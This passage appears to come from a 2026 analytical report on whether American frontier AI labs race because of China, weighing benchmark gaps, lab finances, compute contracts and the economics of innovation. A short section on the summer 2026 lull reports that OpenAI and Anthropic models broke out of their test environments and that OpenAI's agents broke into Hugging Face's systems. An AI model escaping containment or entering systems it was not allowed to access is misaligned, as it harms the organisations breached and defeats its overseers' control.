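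| April 23, 2026 | OpenAI | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| August 13, 2026 | Anthropic | 0.8 | 5.2 |

Differences of a point or two mean little, because the uncertainty on each score is several points wide. The April figure also overstates OpenAI's lead over other American companies. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview for its Glasswing security project that month, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates the model's score at 161, less than a point behind OpenAI's best.

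On these scores, a Chinese company was the runner-up for only 35 days, from January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, to February 24, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, China stopping during the rest of the period would not have affected the leader.

China falling behind or stopping would have mattered more to American companies lower in the rankings. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than any model from Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, and in August Google's best model was about level with it. For those companies, the nearest competitor was Chinese. If Gan's model is roughly right, removing one contender from a field this crowded would still have a limited effect, since going from five companies to four changed nothing in the model.

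### What insiders say they are racing against

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company concentrates its research on recursive self-improvement because it considers this "the only way to remain at the frontier" of AI research. Pachocki gives almost the same reason for OpenAI's decision, around 2017, to seek much more compute. The essay names no competitor, Chinese or American. But a company has to work to stay at the frontier only if others are advancing it, and in the summer of 2026 the company level with OpenAI was Anthropic.

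Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need capable, well-aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI, including agents that pursue their own objectives. Most of this reason would remain if China stopped, because such agents could come from anywhere. But Pachocki also argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Pachocki wants governments to make international coordination a top priority, which would make little sense if only American companies mattered.

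Coxon is more explicit about competitors. In the resignation thread that CTech quotes, Coxon writes that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are racing to get there first because they believe no one else will act responsibly. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. In the thread, Coxon treats a global race as something governments and companies might still prevent, but the race between Anthropic and OpenAI as already happening. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and said the company had not compromised safety to outlast its competitors in that time.

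Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing hard with each other as they prepare to go public, and that both want to stay ahead of Chinese companies. Government officials tend to mention only China. In the week that Pachocki's essay and Coxon's thread appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

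A few statements can't show how often the feared competitor is American, and people choose their examples to suit their audience. Altman named China when speaking to a Senate committee, while a researcher explaining a resignation has more reason to talk about colleagues and former colleagues. Still, the insiders who describe the race day to day don't talk about it as mainly a contest with China. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, arguing that American companies are racing to AGI while China pursues long-term development.

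### The gap and the pace, 2023 to 2026

If fear of China sets the pace, American models should have improved faster after Chinese models drew close and more slowly after Chinese models fell back. The next table checks this against Epoch AI's scores. Each of the first three periods starts and ends with a model that set a new high score.

| Period | Gap to the best Chinese model, in points | Average days between new highs | Pace, in points a year |
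|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to December 2024 (GPT-4 to o1) | 9.2 at the end of 2023, 3.0 in May 2024, 9.6 at the end of 2024 | 107 | 9 |
| December 2024 to June 2025 (o1 to o3-pro) | 3.0 when R1 came out, 5.5 at the end | 58 | 10 |
| June 2025 to June 2026 (o3-pro to Claude Fable 5) | 2.7 in late July 2025, 10.7 in late April 2026 | 46 | 15 |
| June 9 to August 13, 2026 | 8.9, then 5.2 after Kimi K3 | No new high in 65 days | 0 |

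No Chinese model on Epoch AI's list matched GPT-4's score until September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release. The American frontier hardly moved for most of that time, and rose 3.8 points over the 18 months, or about 2.5 a year. American companies may have moved slowly because China was far behind. But OpenAI also had no close domestic competitor for most of the first year, which explains the slow start equally well.

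Then OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, added 12.7 points between September and December 2024, the sharpest acceleration in the whole record. Chinese models had come within a few points of the frontier that spring, but the research behind OpenAI's reasoning models predated that. Pachocki dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, when the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's admittedly small list scored 28 points below GPT-4.

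DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and it scored 3.0 points below o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, a fifth of what GPT-4 had needed two years earlier. Gul puts the resulting fall in American technology stocks at $1 trillion.

Google released a reasoning model the day after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini after 11 days, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 35. None of these models set a new high. Google set the next one on March 31, 104 days after o1, the longest gap between new highs since reasoning models arrived. OpenAI retook first place in April with o3, which had been publicly known since December 20, a month before R1. The pace that spring was about 10 points a year, no faster than the average for the previous two years.

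The compute record doesn't suggest a reaction either. In Epoch AI's estimates, the largest American training run grew from 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations for GPT-4 to 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or roughly fourfold each year. Most of the increase had already come with Grok 3, which xAI announced four weeks after R1, too soon for R1 to have prompted so large a run. OpenAI's GPT-5 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4, and less than a seventh as much as Grok 4, but scored higher than Grok 4. Several of these figures are speculative, and companies keep most of the equivalent numbers for 2026 private. Capital spending would take even longer to show a reaction, since companies commit to data centers years ahead.

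Several measurements show China gaining on the United States over 18 months in 2025–26. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing an average gap of 10 to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June.

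On Epoch AI's scores, by contrast, the gap in points was smallest in late July 2025 and had almost quadrupled by the following April. That month American government testers put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The measures disagree partly because the frontier is speeding up, so each month of lag covers more progress. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

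Someone who sees AI development as a race could find a pattern in how the pace changed. Companies need time to respond, so a scare in January 2025 might affect models released much later. The frontier rose fastest, at about 16 points a year, between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That stretch began two weeks after the gap with China was smallest. The gap was widest in late April 2026, and a lull followed that summer.

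There are two reasons to doubt this reading. First, the gap is the American score minus the Chinese score, so faster American progress widens it, whatever the cause. Second, the variation in pace is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 is a single straight line, and none of the 13 models that set new highs is much more than two points from it. Over the same period, the gap to China ranged from under 3 points to nearly 14.

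A steady pace doesn't prove that China has no effect, though. Companies already moving as fast as they could would keep the same pace whether China was three points behind or fourteen. Leaders may also be responding to where they expect China to be in two years, with little regard for where it is today. Bessent warned about what would happen if China "were to pull ahead". If leaders think that way, the pace could depend heavily on China and still show no relation to the current gap. Distinguishing these explanations would require evidence of what happens when companies slow down, or when China's prospects change as well as its position.

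### The lull of summer 2026

Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, still held the highest score on Epoch AI's list on August 13. American companies released at least 14 models in those nine weeks, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored less than a point below Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Axios described as a generational leap, ended the lull on September 3, 86 days after Fable 5. That was a shorter wait than in early 2025. On public scores alone, this was an ordinary pause. In mid-August the highest score was two points below Epoch AI's trend line and still within the range Epoch AI gave for the next record-setting model.

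The lull was unusual because companies were deliberately holding back. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments that summer and entered other organizations' computers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By July 30, Altman was saying the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Siegler reports that in mid-August OpenAI said it was pausing development of its most advanced models, which it called "pacing", while it worked through possible wider problems with their alignment.

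Siegler lists other possible causes. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, which gave companies a reason to wait. Cynics suspected that companies wanted to shut out smaller competitors or control their costs before going public, or that they had run out of compute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, written in July, suggested that companies were holding back stronger models they had finished because the law on releasing them was unclear. These explanations could all be partly true. The break-ins are the best documented, and Altman directly linked them to the pause in training. The other causes would delay releases more than research.

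None of these explanations involves China falling behind, and China was catching up. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites) and cost 40% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On Epoch AI's index, K3 cut China's gap with the United States from 8.9 points to 5.2. If American companies' pace depended on the size of that gap, they should have sped up, but within about two weeks OpenAI's chief executive was explaining why the company had paused training.

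OpenAI's pause is the best evidence in the record that an American company can slow for its own reasons while the Chinese rival is gaining. But the pause covered only part of OpenAI's work and ended within weeks, and the company may have expected to make up the time. Huamani also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, its nearest competitor, disclosed their break-ins about a week apart and that both paused some of their testing. Each could therefore hold back with less fear that the other would pull ahead, which suggests that the domestic competitor mattered more than the Chinese one.

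Kimi K3 also illustrates how a strong rival might slow the race. Axios argued that a cheap model close to the frontier undermines American companies' pricing power, their high valuations and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. R1 had already frightened investors in 2025. A close rival gives a company a reason to hurry but may leave it with less money to do so. If Chinese models disappeared, both effects would end, and American companies could have more money for research than they do now.

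### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had been using American chips by renting computing power in data centers in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for supplying large amounts of such computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, about six months apart.

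Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November. One of the sources said that American companies' defenses against distillation had already delayed it, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. Z.AI released a smaller model instead and says a new design lets that model match others three or four times its size. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the defenses and the chip rule together as a threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

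At the pace of the past two years, the American frontier rises by about 7 points in six months. If Moonshot's next major model took six months longer, the company's gap just before that release could be 7 points wider than otherwise. The national gap would widen less, because other Chinese companies would still release models. Since January 2025 Chinese models have set 12 national highs on Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI each set at least one. All four might lose access to overseas compute, but they probably don't depend on it equally. A lag of nine months, Ahmed's upper figure, would be longer than the recent average but within the range of the past few years.

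The rule is a better test of race framing than any earlier period because it affects what China can expect to do next as well as where it stands now. Leaders who feared a future rival have less reason to fear one with fewer chips. The test is still imperfect, partly because American companies helped cause China's delays by blocking distillation. The rule was also only two weeks old in early December, and most American models released before the spring of 2027 will probably come from work planned before it took effect.

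A slowdown in 2027 would be hard to attribute to China's problems, because Anthropic announced its training delay, for security and alignment reasons, in the same month that the rule took effect. If Anthropic's American competitors keep going while it waits, they will pass it whether or not Moonshot has a new model.

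## Customers, investors and spending already committed

Most of the money behind American AI comes from customers and investors, few of whom pay to beat China. Both groups still give companies reasons to hurry. Customers can switch to a better or cheaper model, and investors have paid in advance for growth they expect better models to bring. If China stopped, these pressures would weaken only where Chinese models affect the prices American companies can charge.

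### Revenue and the compute that earns it

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was larger, at $16.8 billion for the same quarter, up 45%, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the company's finances.

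The companies differ more in what they spend. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Mowshowitz (2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Adjusted figures leave out some large costs, such as paying employees in shares, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

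Anthropic earned $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Less than a third of the compute bill went on serving customers and most of it went on research and development, by the estimate Downing (2026) takes from the filing in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI's older estimate for OpenAI gives a similar split. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, only about $2 billion of it on running models for users. In Gan's model, racing companies devote half of their compute to research, which may be a little low.

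Anthropic's revenue now covers its compute spending. According to Parekh, the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It could therefore sustain research on the scale of early 2026 without new money from investors. OpenAI couldn't, because its customers cover less than half of its costs.

### Why selling one model leads to building the next

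AI models lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Even at the slowest of those rates, the price halves about every four months. At that rate, a company selling an unchanged model at the market price would after a year have to sell nine times as many tokens (the units of text companies charge for) to keep its revenue steady. Part of the fall comes from lower running costs, so profits needn't shrink as fast as prices.

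Open-weight models limit what a company can charge. Once anyone with enough chips can run a model of the same quality, customers have little reason to pay the original developer much more than the model costs to run. The best open-weight models were about four months behind on Epoch AI's index in 2026, so a company has about that long before its newest model has a cheap equivalent. Anthropic has a lot to lose, because its customers paid nearly seven times what their use cost. It spent $2.4 billion on serving the tokens that brought in its $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its margins may be smaller than those figures suggest. Before the filing, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* estimated them at 44%.

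Customers can respond to a difference in price or quality almost at once. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum. By June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than its revenue in the second quarter.

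Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how quickly customers switch between AI companies. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth to a period when its models were less useful in practice than OpenAI's. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links OpenAI's recovery to demand for its more recent models. But OpenAI also cut its prices sharply, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of the quarter. Anthropic still added about $5.2 billion in quarterly revenue, compared with roughly $3.3 billion for OpenAI. In a market growing this fast, a company can have the weaker model for a few months and still add a lot of revenue.

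Chinese developers matter mainly because their open-weight models push prices down. If they stopped, fewer cheap equivalents would appear and American models would hold their prices for longer. A company selling an ageing model would then have a little more time before it needed a new one. The effect would be partial, because published weights would remain available and OpenAI's price cuts were aimed at least as much at Anthropic as at Chinese developers.

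### Whether a company without competitors would keep improving

If every competitor disappeared, customers would have no other company to buy from. Economists have argued for more than 60 years about whether the remaining company would still innovate.

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave the classic reason to expect less innovation from a monopolist, which is that profits from a better product partly replace profits it already earns. Suppose that customers buy 100 − P units of a product at a price of P dollars, and that an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from $60 to $50. A monopolist would charge $80 before the invention and earn $400, then charge $75 and earn $625, a gain of $225. If many firms were instead competing and selling at their cost of $60, a firm that alone had the invention could charge just under $60, sell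 40 units and earn about $400, having earned nothing before. Economists call the monopolist's smaller gain the replacement effect.

The invention is worth more to the monopolist if it expects someone else to get it first. In the same example, a newcomer with costs of $50 would undercut the monopolist and take all its customers. The monopolist would earn $625 with the invention and nothing without it, so the invention is worth $625 to it, more than it is worth to the newcomer. *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) makes this argument. It is probably the best economic case for race framing, since the threat of being overtaken nearly triples what the leader would pay to stay ahead. But any credible newcomer poses this threat, and a leading American company faces several at home.

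In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Mitsuru Igami found the replacement effect among hard disk drive makers. Established manufacturers adopted a new generation of drives more slowly than newcomers, and their reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 57% of the difference.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005) that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the firms are. Stronger competition reduces what two level firms earn by staying level, so both try harder to get ahead. It also reduces what a firm that is well behind would gain by catching up, so that firm tries less. Firms are mostly level where competition is weak, so more competition speeds innovation up. Where competition is already fierce, one firm has usually pulled ahead, and more competition discourages the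 rest. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls.

They found this pattern among 311 British firms between 1973 and 1994, measuring innovation by patents and competition by how thin profit margins were. But *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Aamir Hashmi, 2013) repeated the exercise with American manufacturers and found that innovation declined slightly as competition increased. If the British pattern holds for AI, losing Chinese price competition would make the American companies somewhat less eager to get ahead of one another, because they are closely matched.

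Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon's *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011) is the study that comes closest to removing a rival. It uses quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, quality, sales and research spending at Intel and AMD, which made nearly all the processors for personal computers. In the model, computer owners decide each quarter whether to keep their processor or buy a new one, expecting prices to fall and quality to improve. Intel and AMD set their prices and research budgets with those decisions in mind. After fitting the model to the data, Goettler and Gordon solved it again without AMD.

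Without a rival, Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster. That is a small change, enough to raise a 30% annual rate of improvement to about 31%. Higher prices would also have cost consumers about $12 billion a year.

Processors last for years, so even a seller with no rivals competes with the chips it has already sold. It earns nothing more from its existing customers until it offers them something good enough to replace those chips. Without AMD, Intel could also have charged more for each improvement, which would have made research more profitable.

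Nobody observed Intel without AMD, so the figure is only as reliable as the model. Later events suggest a different answer. AMD fell well behind in the early 2010s, and Intel kept its mainstream desktop processors at four cores until 2017, when AMD released competing processors with eight. Intel moved to six within the year. Intel also had manufacturing trouble in that period, so weak competition is only part of the explanation.

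Goettler and Gordon's result applies less well to AI companies because they mostly don't sell durable goods. A subscriber pays every month whether or not the model has improved, so a monopolist could leave its model alone and keep collecting. Intel couldn't do this with processors its customers already owned. Charging by use gives a company more reason to improve its model, because revenue grows when the model can take on more work. A new model that opens up new kinds of work replaces little of the old one's revenue, so Arrow's effect is weak. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so most of its sales were additional to those it already had.

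Open-weight models are a partial exception, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep it indefinitely. A lone American company would have to sell something better than every open-weight model already published, including Chinese ones, much as Intel had to improve on its old chips. That would force some improvement, but the standard it had to beat would no longer rise. Such a company would probably improve its models more slowly than companies do now and put more effort into improvements that bring in new customers. Neither Arrow's reasoning nor the chip study provides a numerical estimate for AI.

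### How a forecast of progress becomes a bill

A frontier company has to estimate how much compute it will need years before it knows what its models will earn. Once it signs contracts based on that estimate, it is committed to the spending.

Long leases do this most directly. A company that rents a data center agrees to pay for a fixed number of years, often whether or not it uses the machines, and the owner uses that promise to borrow money for construction. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven compute contracts worth $630 billion, $441 billion (70%) of which Anthropic can't cancel. Other totals run from Kahn's $475 billion for cloud computing alone to about $800 billion in Parekh's account, depending mainly on whether they include leased chips. One set of five-year leases, for Google's own AI chips, comes to about $161 billion.

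Buying chips puts pressure on a company to use them soon, because they lose value as faster ones come out. A company that waits a year to use them wastes a good part of their useful life. Anthropic used to rent nearly all its compute from companies that owned the equipment, but it now plans to buy some chips itself and to equip data centers that others operate (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic would then bear more of the risk of waiting.

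Much larger companies have made the same kind of commitment. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) gives Bloomberg's count of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to spend as of late October. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than those businesses bring in.

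Companies in that position have to draw on savings or borrow. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). At 5% interest, $300 billion of bonds would cost them $15 billion a year, and they would also have to repay the principal on fixed dates. The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

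Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Microsoft are circular in that both companies are large investors in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to buy compute from both. Those promises give the cloud companies a reason to build more data centers, and the revenue makes their investment in Anthropic look sound. If Anthropic's growth disappointed, they would lose both a customer and the value of their shares in it. Kahn reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but also that it expected its growth rate to decline.

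Share prices are the loosest of these obligations. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company had sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 21 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. At that revenue and a 30% profit margin, it would take about 70 years to earn back the price, so buyers at that valuation are paying for growth.

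A single share held by a company of Anthropic's co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so other shareholders can't decide those matters by voting. They influence the company through its share price, which determines how cheaply it can raise more money and how much its employees' shares are worth.

Fundraising by one company also puts pressure on the others. When Anthropic first filed to go public in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said Anthropic's lead over other companies could be brief, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

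### What a year's delay would cost

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, which is $15 billion a year. By Tully's figures, Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If that ratio held for this contract, the compute would bring in $31.2 billion a year.

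Suppose the company was counting on its next model to earn that amount, and the model comes a year late. The payments stay the same, so the cost of the delay depends on how much the existing model can earn in the meantime.

| What happens in the year | Revenue | Left after the $15 billion payment | Change from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model arrives on time | $31.2 billion | $16.2 billion | none |
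| Existing model earns three quarters of the planned revenue | $23.4 billion | $8.4 billion | −$7.8 billion |
| Existing model earns half | $15.6 billion | $0.6 billion | −$15.6 billion |
| Existing model earns a quarter | $7.8 billion | −$7.2 billion | −$23.4 billion |
| Machines stand idle | $0 | −$15 billion | −$31.2 billion |

The contract pays for itself as long as the existing model brings in at least 48% of the planned revenue. Salaries and other costs would raise that threshold. A six-week delay would cost about a ninth as much as a year-long delay, or $1.8 billion if the existing model brought in half of the planned revenue.

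The table may overstate the loss, because a company that slows its research can move machines from research to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used less than a third of its compute to serve customers, and that share earned all of its revenue. If demand were strong enough, the machines moved from research could earn more than their rent. But the company would probably have to lower its prices to sell two or three times as many tokens from the same model.

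In Gan's model, if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a company with no competitors keeps racing only if a year's delay costs it about 20% of its value. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, that is $280 billion. If a delay left all of Anthropic's non-cancellable compute idle for a year, it would cost $88 billion, assuming the $441 billion falls due evenly over five years. If the delay also postponed the rest of Anthropic's plans by a year, investors who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would value the same profits about 9% less, a further loss of $127 billion.

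The total is $215 billion, or 15% of the company's value. That falls short of Gan's threshold even under the harsh assumption that the machines sit idle, so fixed payments probably wouldn't make a lone company race if its leaders thought the danger that high. But the threshold falls with the risk. At a 10% risk of catastrophe it would be about 8% a year, and a bill of this size would be enough to make the company race.

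### Why slower research might pay

Slowing down would save money too. If Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, which is consistent with its filing, halving that would have saved $3 billion. Its adjusted operating income, $1.62 billion according to Tully, would have nearly tripled if customers had stayed. The saving would be smaller where contracts can't be canceled, because Anthropic would have to find another use for the machines. OpenAI, which loses more than it earns, has even more to gain from spending less.

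In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that a costly race to build the largest models may be a poor way to attract customers. There is some evidence for this. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that many companies were balking at the cost of AI, and that a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain had found that the expected value hadn't materialized. Altman called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Customers with this complaint would rather have a cheaper version of a model they already use than a smarter model.

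But making models cheaper also takes research, often the same research that makes them better. A saving that would benefit the whole industry can also hurt the first company to make it, because customers would move to its domestic competitors. Albergotti's argument is therefore a stronger reason for companies to welcome a slowdown that binds all of them than for one to slow down alone. It may also explain some of their enthusiasm for such a slowdown.

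Investors might force a slowdown that no company chose. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers' shares fell by a quarter over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections would delay data centers. China's progress wasn't among these worries.

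The sell-off had some effect on who could raise money. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported doubts that Anthropic could go public on schedule. KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) reported that every other technology company had dropped off the autumn calendar by the time Anthropic listed. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027. Yet Anthropic raised its record sum, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Investors had become choosier, but they were still willing to pay for a frontier company.

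A longer funding shortage would affect the companies unequally. OpenAI loses about $44 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so it depends on new funding. If that ran out, it would presumably cut research before it cut service to paying customers. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale, and could carry on for years. AI development would slow, but the number of companies able to keep up would fall more sharply.

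Going public hasn't so far prevented a modest delay either. Anthropic announced its six-week postponement of training less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Six weeks is too short to show how shareholders would react to a year-long delay.

### Which spending depends on the next model

The need for research compute depends entirely on continuing to develop better models, and research accounts for more than half of Anthropic's compute bill. The compute that serves today's customers depends on this much less, because they already pay for existing models and would keep paying for some time if nothing better appeared. They would pay less as competitors and open-weight models caught up.

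The contracts for future compute fall between these two. If Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments were spread evenly over five years, they would cost $88 billion a year, about a third more than its third-quarter revenue rate of $67 billion a year. One more quarter of growth like the last would be enough to cover them, and that growth could come from more people using existing models. The full $800 billion would cost $160 billion a year, about 2.4 times that rate, and sales on that scale probably depend on models that can do more than today's. The even schedule is a simplification, since some contracts run longer and payments may rise over time.

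The trillions that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and others have promised to spend are less tied to any one model. Buildings and power connections last for decades and can serve any customer, and a cloud company can rent its chips to anyone. The risk for these companies is that total demand for AI stops growing, which could happen even if models kept improving. Share prices are the most closely tied to particular models, because at 21 times revenue, nearly all of Anthropic's value depends on sales it hasn't made yet.

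Revenue from existing models could probably sustain the data centers now running and, at Anthropic, roughly the research budget of early 2026. It couldn't sustain the planned expansion or the valuations. Chinese developers affect this balance mainly by lowering prices. Without their open-weight models, each American model would earn more for longer, and the companies could cover the same costs while releasing fewer new models.

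## Scientific momentum: shared knowledge, AI that speeds AI research, and researchers' motives

If China stopped, customers and investors would keep paying for AI, and research may also continue on its own momentum. Scientists build on earlier results, companies keep using the machines they own, and AI models help design their successors. Momentum here means the progress that would continue if the rival were gone and nobody had a new commercial reason to spend more. Existing revenue would still come in, so the main test of momentum is what happens to progress when budgets stop growing, and a harsher test is what happens when they disappear.

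### Gasoline from coal

The historian Thomas Hughes introduced the idea in *Technological Momentum in History* (1969), a study of the German chemical industry. In 1913 BASF began making ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. Explosives need ammonia, and BASF built much larger plants when the First World War created huge demand for them. After the war it had less work for its equipment and for its chemists and engineers, whose skills were rare. It turned to making methanol by similar methods, and then to making gasoline by adding hydrogen to coal. Friedrich Bergius had invented the coal process and carried out its early development in 1910–25 (Stranges, *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*). IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, started production in 1927.

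Hughes argued that the company's accumulated skills, plants and careers pushed it to find another use for the same technique. Then oil prices collapsed, and imported gasoline became much cheaper than gasoline from coal. IG Farben continued the project at a loss until December 1933, when the Nazi government agreed to guarantee the fuel's price. According to the Science History Institute, the coal works later "kept Germany fighting" in the Second World War.

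Momentum therefore carried the company from one product to the next and through several years of losses, but long-term funding had to come from a sponsor that wanted the fuel for its own reason, independence from imported oil. By analogy, an AI company that lost its rival would probably look for new uses and new sponsors before it broke up its research teams.

### Published methods and models

The models that Chinese developers have already published would remain available if China stopped. A company in another country could build on Kimi K3 and start only some months behind the frontier, so a Chinese stop would be less likely to leave the United States unchallenged.

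Knowledge flows mostly from leaders to followers, though. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones too. Slowing Chinese companies should affect American ones less, because American companies would lose a source of new published techniques but keep their own.

They also keep much of their useful knowledge private. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

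Published methods mostly help followers reach a known level of capability at lower cost, as DeepSeek did with R1. A developer that wants to go beyond that level still has to pay for experiments and training.

### Progress on a frozen budget

Some progress would continue even if companies bought no more chips, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of the compute used to train it and a "compute multiplier" that comes from better algorithms. If budgets stopped growing, training runs would soon stop growing too, but the multiplier could still rise, though more and more slowly because researchers find the easy improvements first.

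A rough calculation shows how fast the pace might fall. Suppose that larger training runs and better algorithms each supply half of progress, and that better algorithms triple what a chip can do each year. Then freeze the number of chips and people. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, which is 1 at the freeze, and suppose that each doubling of A makes further improvements twice as hard to find. Algorithms then improve at

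A^(s − 1)

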